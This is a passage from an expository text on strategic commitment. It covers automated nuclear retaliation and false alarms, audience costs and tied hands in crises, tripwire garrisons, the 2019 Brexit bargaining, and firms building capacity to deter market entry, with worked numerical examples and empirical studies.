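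The limit on false triggers is lower if the device makes an attack worse. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single missile or even a nuclear explosion, assuming it was an accident. An automatic device would remove that choice. If it doubled the average harm from the attacks that still happened, those attacks would count as 0.4% instead of 0.2%, and false triggers would have to stay below 0.6%.

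Nobody could confirm so low a rate just by watching the device, because it would take about 373 years without a false trigger to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.8% a year. Engineers can instead test the parts separately and calculate the risk. Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But such calculations cover only the failures that somebody has thought of, and some past false alarms have had odd causes.

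On 5 October 1960, a new American warning station in Greenland reported a massive missile attack after radar signals reflected off the rising moon. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors, whose command centres received an alarm about a missile attack from China and called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, a Soviet system treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as real.

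The best-known false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported several missiles launched from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. His crew found no fault in the equipment, but they saw no launch on the visual display, and Petrov thought a real American attack would involve more than a few missiles. Investigators later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

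Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to pass on the warning, and that the leaders might have ordered retaliation at once if he had. Podvig thinks this danger "somewhat exaggerated". The initial alarm appears to have reached the General Staff automatically, before Petrov's assessment. At most, the leaders would probably have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions, which would not have come.

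A machine that launched on any warning of a missile attack would have started a war in 1978, 1979 and 1983. Even spread over forty years, three false triggers amount to 7.5% a year, more than nine times the limit. None of these warnings would have triggered a machine that waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory. It could still launch by mistake if a single accidental explosion coincided with a loss of communications, but that combination is much rarer. The choice of trigger may therefore matter more than whether a person or a computer gives the final order.

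The system in the Estonia scenario has the more dangerous kind of trigger, because it responds to signs of missiles and aircraft before anything has exploded. Russia's actual warning system may be in poor condition. Podvig reported in *Russian Nuclear Forces* in December 2025 that only one of its early-warning satellites appeared to be working, although he later wrote that the satellites "may not be dead yet".

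People can also prevent a false alarm from spreading by comparing what they know. American duty officers at several centres see both data from some of the sensors and a central analysis of all of them, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). If either indicates a threat, the centres hold a conference call. But people who question false orders may also question real ones. In the mid-1970s, a fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. The others were right to ignore it, but an enemy who learned of this could have wondered how many would obey a real order to launch.

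### An American dead hand

Two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States should build its own automatic system. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarize this kind of argument, hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave leaders less time to respond. A surprise attack might destroy the command system before leaders could act, or frighten them into a bad decision. If retaliation did not depend on how quickly leaders acted, an enemy would have less reason to attack.

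Most specialists oppose automating retaliation, including many who see other uses for AI in nuclear forces, such as sorting data from warning sensors. An automatic system could fail, or an enemy or a terrorist group could hack it. If it relied on machine learning, engineers might not be able to tell why it reached a decision, and they would have almost no data from real nuclear wars to train it on. It might also act too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake, and the destruction of a city could not be reversed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though the market later recovered.

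The argument from lack of time also assumes that leaders must respond before they are killed. The Soviet Union dealt with the same danger by protecting its missiles and giving a surviving crew the authority to launch. The United States keeps many of its warheads on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so it can also wait. An automatic system would most strengthen threats that leaders would not want to carry out even with plenty of time, such as a nuclear response to a conventional attack, but Lowther and McGiffin's case for speed does not justify automating those threats.

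Schwartz and Horowitz find that automation may bring leverage, but they do not recommend it, and they warn that it may tempt other governments. They note that the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France have all made some public commitment to keep human control over nuclear weapons, while Russia has not. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

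These pledges remain loose. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in a nuclear launch, but finds no agreed definitions or way to hold anyone to account. Its author, Daryl Kimball, calls for the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding agreement. He also wants them to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give the people in control more time to think.

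Perimeter, as Podvig describes it, would already meet a promise to keep a human in control, because somebody in the bunker has to give the order. A system in which an officer has a few seconds to approve a computer's launch recommendation might also meet it. Because the promise allows both systems, we can infer little from it about how likely a false alarm is to start a war.

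## Do public promises and exposed troops tie a government's hands?

A government can make retreat harder without making the decision to fight automatic. Its leader can publicly promise to defend an ally, or post soldiers where an attacker would have to kill them. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways such steps can convince an opponent. A leader ties his hands by creating a penalty that he will suffer only if he backs down. He sinks costs by spending something he can't recover whether or not he backs down.

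### Tying hands and sinking costs

Suppose a rival might seize a government's island, and a war to keep it would do the government 8 units of harm. A determined government values the island at 12, so it would gain 4 by fighting. A reluctant one values it at 5 and would lose 3 by fighting, so it would rather give the island up and get 0. The rival doesn't know which kind it faces, and will stay away only if it expects a war.

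The leader can tie his hands by publicly promising to defend the island. If he would lose 6 at home for breaking the promise, even a reluctant leader will fight, because he loses only 3 by fighting. If the rival understands this and stays away, the leader loses nothing by having promised. A penalty of 2 would be too small to make him fight, like the undersized forfeits in the house sale.

Now suppose the government spends 6 on mobilizing its army instead. A reluctant government gets −6 if it gives in and −9 if it fights, so it still prefers to give in by the same margin of 3. The spending can show the rival which kind of government it faces, even though it doesn't change what that government will do. If the rival is certain to stay away once it sees the army mobilize, a determined government spends 6 to keep an island worth 12. That leaves it with 6, which is better than the 4 it would get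 from a war. A reluctant government would spend 6 to keep an island worth only 5, so it doesn't mobilize. The signal works if mobilizing costs between 5 and 8. Below 5, reluctant governments would mobilize too, and above 8, a determined government would rather fight.

Fearon thought leaders should generally prefer to tie their hands when they can, although this raises the risk of war. In the example, the promise costs the government no money if it works, but it can push a reluctant government into a war over an island it would otherwise have given up. Many real measures both sink costs and tie hands, since mobilizing an army costs money and also makes a later retreat more embarrassing.

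### Crises as contests before an audience

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) had already based a theory of crises on audience costs, which are what a leader loses at home by backing down. In his model, two leaders confront each other in public, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate. Audience costs grow the longer the confrontation lasts.

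A simplified case shows how this can decide a crisis. Suppose each leader would lose 3 points in a war. Leader A has an attentive public, and each week of confrontation adds 1 point to his penalty for backing down. Leader B's public adds only 0.25 points a week. After three weeks, A would lose as much by retreating as by fighting, but for another nine weeks B would lose less by retreating. B has the last clear chance to avoid a war, so he should give way. If B's public were as attentive as A's, both leaders would lose their reason to retreat in the same week, and they could end up in a war that neither wanted. They might still let the confrontation last that long because, in Fearon's model, neither knows how willing the other is to fight.

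Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Visible differences in military strength have no direct effect once a crisis begins, because the leaders took them into account before starting it. He expected democracies to have the advantage, since voters can remove a leader who bluffs. He also suggested that clearer signals might help democracies keep the peace with one another.

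### Do voters punish an empty threat?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested the theory with experiments in opinion surveys. People read about a foreign crisis and then judged how the president had handled it. They thought worse of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out. This was true throughout the population, and especially among the politically active. Those who disapproved mentioned the president's inconsistency, the damage to the country's credibility and his general incompetence.

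The penalty also grew with escalation, as Fearon's model requires. Trager reports in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz found a larger penalty when leaders backed down after fighting had begun, but no evidence that a display of force beforehand raised it. Audience costs may therefore be less useful for avoiding a war, because a leader would have to raise them before it starts.

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, pointed out that people may dislike a leader who makes an empty threat because he broke his word or because he threatened force at all. To separate these reasons, the experiment included a third president, who made the threat and carried it out. Comparing him with the president who stayed out gives the penalty for belligerence, and comparing him with the one who backed down gives the penalty for inconsistency. On a seven-point approval scale,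 the penalty was 0.56 for belligerence and 0.80 for inconsistency. About 40% of the total penalty of 1.36 was therefore for making the threat, and a leader can avoid that part only by not threatening force.

In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* (2024), Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven democracies, with about 2,000 people in each comparison. In their scenario, one country invades its neighbour. The table gives the differences in approval reported in their supplement, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*.

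| | Threatens and fights, compared with staying out | Backs down, compared with fighting | Backs down, compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study (United States) | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |
| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
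| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |

People in all seven countries thought worse of a leader who backed down than of one who had stayed out, so the basic finding holds beyond the United States. But the American penalty was less than half the original one, and Americans now approved of a leader who used force. The researchers suspect that the war in Ukraine had made intervention more popular.

The penalty for backing down instead of fighting is largest in Nigeria, where people most wanted their leader to use force, and smallest in Israel, where they least wanted it. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the penalty and the wish for force are both measured against the same leader who fights. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent anger at a broken promise may be disappointment that the leader didn't intervene. In that case, the public's wish for force already binds him, and his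 threat may add little.

Other experiments cast doubt on how much voters care about consistency. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that voters care more about whether a leader seems competent than about how well he manages the country's reputation. Casler and Clark's *Trade Rage* (2021) found that Americans disliked a president's threat to impose tariffs but generally supported his backing down. That support weakens the threat as a commitment, which depends on retreat being unpopular.

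### Did leaders use the tactic in real crises?

Survey participants have just read that the president broke his word, but real voters may hardly notice. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, therefore searched the history of crises since 1945. They found no case in which the public opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished him for failing to act, which would have been the clearest support for the theory. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, but only where the public had been hawkish before anyone made a threat.

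They concentrated on cases that should have suited the theory, including crises with a clear ultimatum. In the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain issued an ultimatum to Egypt and later backed down, and they classify it as a case in which the public did not punish the leader for backing down. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union gave way to a democracy, but they conclude that audience costs were not the reason.

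One explanation is that leaders seldom burn their bridges. They usually warn of "grave consequences" without saying what these will be or what would trigger them. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises that found no case in which a threat created a new commitment. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight. Vague wording leaves room for the excuses that Schelling recommended to bargainers who need a way out, such as claiming that the threat did not cover what the other side did. A president can also say that new information has changed his mind. In a 2009 survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, this justification made audience costs "shrink dramatically".

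The opposing government may also fail to recognize the commitment. It would have to know how the other country's public felt and believe that voters would punish their leader for inconsistency, but people tend to think an opponent is more united than it is. An authoritarian ruler may therefore see a democracy as uniformly hostile and not realize that its voters have made it hard for their leader to back down.

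It can also be hard to tell whether a public commitment made a government stand firm or only announced that it already intended to. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising letters to the French, and some observers thought this tied his hands. But the public was already furious, hard-liners in his cabinet were pressing him not to yield, and Britain had a far stronger navy, so France had good reasons to give way even without the letters.

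The historian Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises similarly found no evidence of audience costs, according to the encyclopedia entry *Audience cost*.

Defenders of the theory reply that large audience costs should be almost impossible to observe. A leader who expects to lose office for breaking a promise will keep it or never make it, so the broken promises that historians can study are mostly those that carried little penalty. Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, note that some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. They estimated the costs indirectly, by working out what size of penalty would best explain how governments behave in disputes, so the estimates depend on how accurate their model of leaders' behaviour is. They describe two competing effects of audience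 costs, which make leaders stand firm once they are in a dispute but also make them warier of starting one.

Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that a threat binds a leader only if he risks punishment for not carrying it out. The rarity of clear threats could mean either that audience costs bring little leverage or that leaders fear these costs and avoid incurring them.

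Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, builds a wider theory on the second possibility. He argues that governments avoid tying their hands because some of the methods would work, and would then drag them into the wrong war. All alliance treaties since 1945 contain flexible language that lets a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. Reiter treats President Lyndon Johnson, who believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged him to defend South Vietnam, as an exception among American leaders. He finds governments more willing to sink costs, which makes them more believable without limiting their choices. He restricts his claim to decisions about war, where a mistaken commitment can be catastrophic, and does not say that governments never tie their hands.

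### Soldiers who are there to be killed

During the Cold War, West Berlin was surrounded by communist East Germany, and the American, British and French soldiers stationed there could not have held it against the Soviet army. Schelling argued that they were still useful because their deaths in an attack would make it very hard for their governments not to escalate. The Soviet Union would therefore expect an attack to lead to a wider war, even if it doubted that an American president would otherwise fight for a distant city.

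Suppose an attacker would gain 1 by taking the city unopposed and lose 9 if this led to a wider war. Attacking is worthwhile only if he puts the chance of a wider war below 10%. If he puts it at 5% without a garrison, a garrison that raises his estimate by just over 5 percentage points would deter him, so a small force might be enough.

Exposed troops do less to commit their government if the attacker can win quickly. Suppose the defending government rates the harm from losing the city at 10 and the harm from defending it at 8, so it would fight to hold on. If the city falls before help arrives, the government has to decide whether to retake it, which would do harm of, say, 30. The soldiers' deaths may raise the harm from doing nothing to 15, but that is still less than 30, so the government stays out. With a garrison large enough to hold until help came, the government would still have faced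 the 10 and 8 it started with, and would have fought. Reiter and Paul Poast made this kind of criticism in 2021, arguing that a token force cannot stop an attacker from seizing what he wants, and that the soldiers' deaths need not bring their government into the war.

Deaths can also lead a government to withdraw its troops. In October 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and within four months President Reagan had ordered the marines there back to their ships. Those marines were peacekeepers rather than a tripwire, though, and nobody was trying to conquer an American ally.

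Reiter adds in his book that Presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe to tie their own hands. If he is right, this weakens the claim that governments choose to bind themselves this way, but the troops may still have deterred an attack. The Soviet Union could have feared the consequences of killing American soldiers whatever the reason for their presence. It never attacked West Berlin, but it might have held back even without the garrison, since it had other reasons to avoid a war with a nuclear power.

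NATO faces the same question on its border with Russia. In 2017 it stationed four multinational battlegroups of roughly 1,000 soldiers each in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. These forces were too small to stop a large invasion, but an invader would have had to fight soldiers from many member states. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO agreed to enlarge the battlegroups where necessary, and Germany decided to station a full brigade in Lithuania. A larger force makes a quick conquest harder, so the defence depends less on what distant governments do after their soldiers have died.

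### A parliament that may refuse

A negotiator can also point to people at home whose consent he needs. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and each must also get the result accepted at home, often by a parliament. Putnam called the agreements that would pass at home the "win-set". Agreement is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap, and this overlap is the bargaining range. Reiter notes that the idea drew directly on Schelling.

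Suppose two governments, A and B, have 100 to divide. A's parliament will accept any deal that gives its country at least 30, and B's parliament any deal that gives its country at least 20, so A's share can be anywhere from 30 to 80. If A's parliament would reject anything below 60, the range narrows to 60 to 80, and A's negotiator will do better if the other side believes him about that limit. If it would reject anything below 85, no deal is possible. A difficult parliament has the same effect as the buyer's bet, including the risk of ruling out every agreement.

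A limit on what a negotiator can accept gives her leverage only if it is outside her control. If a prime minister can order her party to vote for whatever she signs, her parliament gives her no leverage. The limit also helps only if the other governments need her agreement. The European Union passes many laws by qualified majority, so the other members can sometimes outvote a minister whose parliament will not let her compromise.

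A parliament helps its negotiator demand a better agreement if it will reject a poor one. It can also weaken him if it fears a breakdown more than he does, because forbidding him to leave without an agreement takes away his threat to walk out. Britain's negotiations with the European Union in 2019 involved both.

### Britain's threat to leave without an agreement

Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, and under the EU treaty it would leave on a fixed date, with or without an agreement, unless both sides extended the deadline. The agreement that Prime Minister Theresa May negotiated in 2018 included a "backstop" to avoid border checks in Ireland, which would have kept the whole United Kingdom in a customs union with the EU until the two sides found an alternative. The House of Commons rejected the agreement three times in early 2019. EU leaders could see that Parliament would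 not accept these terms, but they refused to reopen the agreement and extended the deadline, eventually to 31 October.

Boris Johnson replaced May in July. He demanded the removal of the backstop and promised to leave on 31 October "do or die". This was a public commitment of the kind Fearon described, and at first the law supported it, because Britain would leave on that date by default. Leaving without an agreement would have hurt both sides, Ireland especially, but it would have hurt Britain more than the EU as a whole. In its own planning papers, the British government warned of long delays at the Channel ports and disrupted supplies of food and medicine.

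The commitment was weak because Parliament could undo it and Johnson did not control Parliament. Most members of the Commons opposed leaving without an agreement. In early September, 21 members of his own party joined the opposition to take control of the parliamentary timetable, and he expelled them from the parliamentary party. Parliament then passed the Benn Act, which took effect on 9 September. It required Johnson to ask the EU for an extension to 31 January 2020 unless Parliament had approved either an agreement or a departure without one by 19 October. He complained that the Act undermined his negotiating position.

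In Schelling's terms, the Act changed who had the last clear chance. Before September, the EU could be sure of preventing a departure without an agreement only by giving Johnson something he would accept. Once the Act obliged him to request an extension, the EU could prevent such a departure on 31 October by granting one. Some threat remained, because every other member state had to consent to an extension, and a British election might later produce a Parliament more willing to leave without an agreement.

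Johnson and the EU reached a new agreement on 17 October that dropped the backstop for the whole country. Northern Ireland would instead keep following many EU rules on goods, with checks on goods arriving from the rest of the United Kingdom, and its assembly would vote periodically on whether to continue. The Commons put off approving the agreement, so Johnson had to request the extension. He sent the letter unsigned, with a second letter arguing against delay, and the EU agreed to extend the deadline.

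The EU reopened an agreement it had called closed, as Johnson's supporters could point out. But it did so more than five weeks after Parliament had weakened his threat, and Johnson also made a large concession. The EU had proposed special arrangements for Northern Ireland alone in February 2018, when May said that no British prime minister could ever agree to them. The new agreement was closer to that proposal than to what Johnson had demanded. The EU may have moved because it still feared a breakdown, or because he had accepted a solution it had always preferred. The outcome fits both explanations, and nobody can observe how the talks would have gone without the threat, or without the Act.

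Johnson broke his promise to leave by 31 October, and six weeks later he won an election with a majority of 80 seats. This fits Snyder and Borghard's view that voters care more about a policy's substance than about whether a leader keeps his word. He also had an unusually good excuse, since Parliament had passed a law forcing him to ask for the delay and he had protested in public. The law weakened his threat abroad, but it may also have protected him from the audience cost of breaking his promise.

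## Can a firm keep rivals out by building capacity first?

Fearon treated sinking costs and tying hands as separate ways to convince an opponent, but a firm that builds a factory before a rival arrives may do both with the same money. It can't recover the cost of the factory, and because it has already paid, it can afford to produce more if the rival appears. Since the 1950s, economists have asked whether established firms (incumbents) use this tactic to keep new firms (entrants) out of their markets. Nobody has to make a demand or a threat, since the entrant can see the factory and work out whether the market is still worth entering.

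### Idle capacity

In 1977 the economist Michael Spence proposed that an incumbent could build more capacity than it needs and leave some of it idle. A potential entrant would stay away because it would expect the incumbent to use all of its capacity after entry and drive the price down.

Suppose the price of a product is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Each unit of capacity costs 30 to build, and each unit of output costs another 10 to make. An entrant must also pay a fixed cost of 25 to enter the market. If the incumbent builds capacity of 50 and the entrant expects it to sell 50 units, the entrant's best choice is to sell 5 units at a price of 45. Each unit costs the entrant 40 to supply, so it earns 25 before the entry cost. That is just enough to break even, and we can assume it stays out. The incumbent, now the only seller, sells 45 units at a price of 55, leaves capacity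 of 5 idle and earns 525.

This plan is weak because the incumbent would not use all its capacity if the rival entered anyway, since each extra unit lowers the price of every other unit it sells. If each firm then chooses its best output given the other's, the incumbent sells 40 units and the entrant sells 10, at a price of 50. The entrant earns 100, or 75 after the entry cost. The incumbent also earns only 100, because it has paid for capacity it doesn't use. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* attribute Spence's result to this flaw, since his entrant believes a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out.

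### Capacity the firm would use

In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit kept Spence's idea but assumed that the entrant expects only what the incumbent would actually do after entry. He argued that the incumbent can still influence those expectations through its earlier decisions. For example, an extra unit of output might cost the incumbent 40 before it builds capacity but only 10 afterward, because the other 30 is already spent. The incumbent is therefore willing to sell more after entry than if it had waited to build.

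In the example, if neither firm builds in advance, each sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 400. Suppose instead that the entry cost is 144 and the incumbent builds capacity of 36 first. The entrant's best response is to sell 12 units at a price of 52, which earns it 144, just enough to cover the entry cost. The entrant can be sure that the incumbent would sell all 36 units, because the last one would add about 16 to the incumbent's revenue, net of the fall in price, and cost only 10 to make. If the incumbent had not already built the capacity, it would not do so at that point, because the full cost of a unit, including capacity, is 40.

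The incumbent therefore keeps the market, sells 36 units at a price of 64 and earns 864. If it let the rival in, it would do best to build 30. The rival would then sell 15, the price would be 55, and the incumbent would earn 450. A monopolist with no potential rival would also build 30 and would earn 900, so keeping the rival out costs the incumbent only 36. Customers pay 64 instead of the 55 they would pay if the rival entered.

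The incumbent can credibly threaten to produce at most 40 units. Beyond that, an extra unit would add less than 10 to its revenue after entry, so it would leave any further capacity idle. An entrant facing 40 units earns 100, so if entry costs less than that, no amount of capacity will keep the entrant out. If entry costs more than 225, the incumbent needs no extra capacity, because the 30 units it would build anyway already make entry unprofitable. The table is based on the assumption that an entrant who would only break even stays out.

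| Entry cost | Capacity the incumbent builds | Does the rival enter? | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 30 | Yes | 450 |
| 100 | 40 | No | 800 |
| 144 | 36 | No | 864 |
| 196 | 32 | No | 896 |
| 256 | 30 | No | 900 |

In this example, capacity that keeps a rival out is never idle. An investigator who looked only for unused factories would miss it.

The capacity must also be hard to resell. Suppose the incumbent could sell each unit of capacity for 25 at any time. Using a unit would then cost it 35 (10 for production plus the 25 it gave up by not selling), and the most it could credibly produce after entry would fall from 40 to about 23. An entrant would earn about 336 against that output, far more than the entry cost of 144.

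### When toughness backfires

In Dixit's model, a rival who sees that the incumbent will produce a lot responds by producing less. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole pointed out in 1984 that this is not true of every market. When firms compete by setting prices, a rival usually responds to a price cut with a cut of its own, so an incumbent that commits to being aggressive may make its rival more aggressive too.

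Suppose two firms sell similar products, and the number of units each sells is 60 minus twice its own price plus the other's price. Each unit costs 30 to make. Both firms charge 40, sell 20 units and earn 200. One firm can buy machinery for 400 that halves its unit cost to 15. If the other firm kept its price at 40, the machinery would raise its owner's profit by 412.50 and pay for itself. But the other firm knows its rival will now charge less, and lowers its own price to 38. The machinery then adds only 378 to its owner's profit, a net loss of 22.

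An incumbent that can't keep its rival out may therefore do better to stay small and look harmless, which Fudenberg and Tirole called the "puppy dog" strategy. But if it can, there will be no price war, and toughness can be profitable in this kind of market too. In the example, the machinery reduces the rival's profit from 200 to 128, enough to keep out a firm that would have to spend 150 to enter.

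Some investments instead make an incumbent less willing to fight. A firm that has won many loyal customers through advertising earns less from all of them if it cuts its price to compete for the rest. A rival that knows this may expect little price competition. Fudenberg and Tirole concluded that such a firm may discourage entry by advertising less.

An entrant can also gain by committing to a small capacity, a tactic that Judith Gelman and Steven Salop called "judo economics" in 1983. Suppose 100 customers will each pay up to $100 for a product that costs $40 to supply, and at equal prices they all prefer the incumbent. The entrant builds a plant that can serve only 20 of them and charges $87. If the incumbent matches this price, it keeps all 100 customers and earns $4,700. If it stays at $100 and loses the 20, it earns $4,800, so it doesn't match. If the entrant could serve everyone at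 $87, the incumbent would have to match the price or lose all its customers.

The newcomer can also build too small a plant. With room for 50 customers, it can charge just under $70 and earn about $1,500, compared with $940 from the smaller plant. With room for 80, it would have to charge less than $52 to avoid a fight, and would earn only about $960. The limit on its size must be real and visible, since the incumbent would have no reason to tolerate a firm that could expand once it had a foothold.

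### How much can capacity protect?

Schmalensee (1981) doubted that building capacity first could protect much profit. He modified Dixit's model slightly and found that, under common assumptions about demand, the monopoly profits an incumbent can shield from entry are worth no more in total than the capital cost of the smallest efficient plant. If that plant cost $50 million, the incumbent could use capacity to protect profits worth at most $50 million.

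Growth in demand also makes it harder to keep rivals out. If demand in the capacity example grew by 30 units at every price, the incumbent could credibly produce up to 50 units after entry instead of 40. But an entrant would earn 400 even against that output, so an entry cost of 144 would no longer deter it. Novy-Marx (2009) argued in *Preempting Preemptive Investment* that a leader can profitably close a market through early investment only under unrealistic assumptions, including that demand neither grows nor changes unpredictably.

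Under other assumptions, an incumbent may hold idle capacity. Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, model two firms that commit to capacity one after the other and then compete on price. Because building takes time, neither can add capacity immediately when competition begins. In some cases, the incumbent keeps the entrant out and holds idle capacity, as Spence had proposed.

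If a market has several incumbents, each would like another to pay for the extra capacity, because all of them benefit when a newcomer stays away. Das Varma and De Stefano (2022), in *Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy*, explain that incumbents acting separately may therefore invest less in deterrence than would maximize the industry's profits. They add that a merger can by itself raise the barriers to entry. So a competition authority that approves a merger because new firms have often entered the market may be relying on evidence that the merger has made out of date.

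### DuPont's white pigment

The best-known industrial case is DuPont's expansion of its capacity to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, paper and plastics. The teaching slides *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* give DuPont 34% of a market with a total capacity of 770,000 tons, ahead of National Lead with 23%. Of the three ways to make the pigment, DuPont alone had mastered a continuous process that used cheap, low-grade ore, and it relied on this process for about two-thirds of its capacity. In the early 1970s, its rivals' costs rose as high-grade ore became scarce and pollution rules tightened.

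DuPont then began to build a plant twice the normal size. Rosenbaum, in *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing*, used the industry's market and cost data to show that the low-cost producer could have added enough capacity to hold the price at a level that stopped its rivals from expanding. The tactic was therefore feasible, but a firm with the lowest costs and a growing market would have had good reason to expand even without rivals to discourage. The US Federal Trade Commission brought an antitrust case against DuPont in 1978 and dismissed it two years later, finding that the expansion was consistent with DuPont's cost advantage and the demand it expected.

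### Is it deterrence or expected demand?

A single case can seldom settle this question, because incumbents build early both when they expect more customers and when they fear a rival. Idle capacity doesn't settle it either, since a firm may have built a large plant because small ones are inefficient or because it overestimated demand.

One way to test whether incumbents build capacity to deter entry is to compare them with firms that have no market to defend. Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, studied investment in 38 chemical products, using statistical models and individual cases. If incumbents were building to keep others out, they should have invested differently from entrants facing similar conditions, but in general the two groups behaved alike. Incumbents rarely built excess capacity in advance to deter entry. This is strong evidence against Spence's version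 of the tactic, at least in chemicals, but weaker evidence against Dixit's, in which the incumbent fully uses the capacity that deters a rival.

The chemical companies did respond once entrants had arrived. In *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, a companion study of 39 products, Lieberman (1987) found that incumbents in highly concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer entered, but cut back to make room when another incumbent expanded. Investing after entry is too late to keep that entrant out, although it might discourage the next one.

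Another way to tell whether an incumbent is building to keep a rival out is to compare markets where the rival might enter with markets where it certainly will. An incumbent building for expected customers should build in both, while one building only to deter entry has no reason to build where entry is certain. In the table above, the incumbent likewise builds more than 30 only when the entry cost is high enough for deterrence to work but low enough for it to be necessary.

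In *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2008) applied this test to American airlines between 1993 and 2004. They used the growth of Southwest Airlines, a low-fare carrier, to identify when a route came under threat. If Southwest already flew from Cleveland and then started flying from Washington Dulles, it could easily add flights between the two. Once Southwest served both ends of a route, it had an 18.5% chance of entering in a given quarter, about 70 times the chance when it served only one end.

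The major airlines cut their fares before Southwest began flying the threatened routes. By the time Southwest was operating at both airports on a route, but not yet flying between them, the major airlines' average fares were 17% lower than they had been two to three years earlier. The total drop reached 29% after Southwest began flying the route, so more than half of it came before entry. The airlines' fares on other routes from the same airports did not fall in the same way, so falling airport costs don't explain the cuts. They also didn't cut fares on routes to other airports in the same city.

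But the airlines do not seem to have used capacity to defend their routes. Goolsbee and Syverson found no statistically significant rise in the number of seats or flights, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. The proportion of occupied seats rose by about 12%, as one would expect if fares fell without much new capacity. Extra flights would also be a weak commitment in Dixit's sense, because an airline can later move the aircraft to another route. A fare cut binds the airline even less, since it can raise the fare again the next day. Goolsbee and Syverson suggest that low fares may instead have built customer loyalty, for example through frequent-flyer schemes, which would leave Southwest with fewer passengers to win over.

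They also examined 223 routes that Southwest announced it would fly as soon as it arrived at the second airport. Entry was practically certain on these routes, and fares did not fall significantly beforehand. This suggests that the fare cuts elsewhere were meant to deter entry, but the difference between the two groups of routes was mostly not significant, so the airlines may have had some other reason to cut fares. If the airlines were trying to keep Southwest out, they often failed, since it had entered 533 of the 704 threatened routes by the end of 2004. It is unknown how many it would have entered if fares had stayed high.

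Casinos provide clearer evidence of deterrence through capacity, because a casino cannot move its floor space to another city and plans for new casinos become known before construction. Cookson (2018), in *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence*, found that American casinos expanded when a competitor planned to open nearby, but only if the plan was not certain to go ahead. The average expansion was 2,300 square feet, and it was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance that the plan would fail.

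If casinos were expanding only because they expected more gamblers, they should also have expanded when a competitor was certain to open. It is less certain that the expansions caused the rivals' plans to fail. Casinos may have been most willing to expand when a rival's plan already looked likely to fail, in which case some of those plans would have failed anyway. Cookson concludes that deterrence works especially well when newcomers face other serious obstacles. This fits the capacity example, where an incumbent can keep out only a rival whose entry cost is already high.

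### Paying early in the laboratory

An experiment can remove the problem of expected demand by fixing what the market is worth. For *Forward induction and entry deterrence*, Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007) recruited 108 students in Barcelona to play two simplified entry games. In the version based on Dixit's model, a player got 60 points for staying out of a market, 120 for having it alone and nothing if both players entered. Before either player chose, the one in the incumbent's role could pay half the cost of entering in advance. If she then stayed out, she got 30 points instead of 60.

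This payment was too small to commit her to entering. If she was sure the other player would enter, she would still do better by staying out and getting 30 than by entering and getting nothing. The payment could help her only if the other player took it as a sign that she meant to enter.

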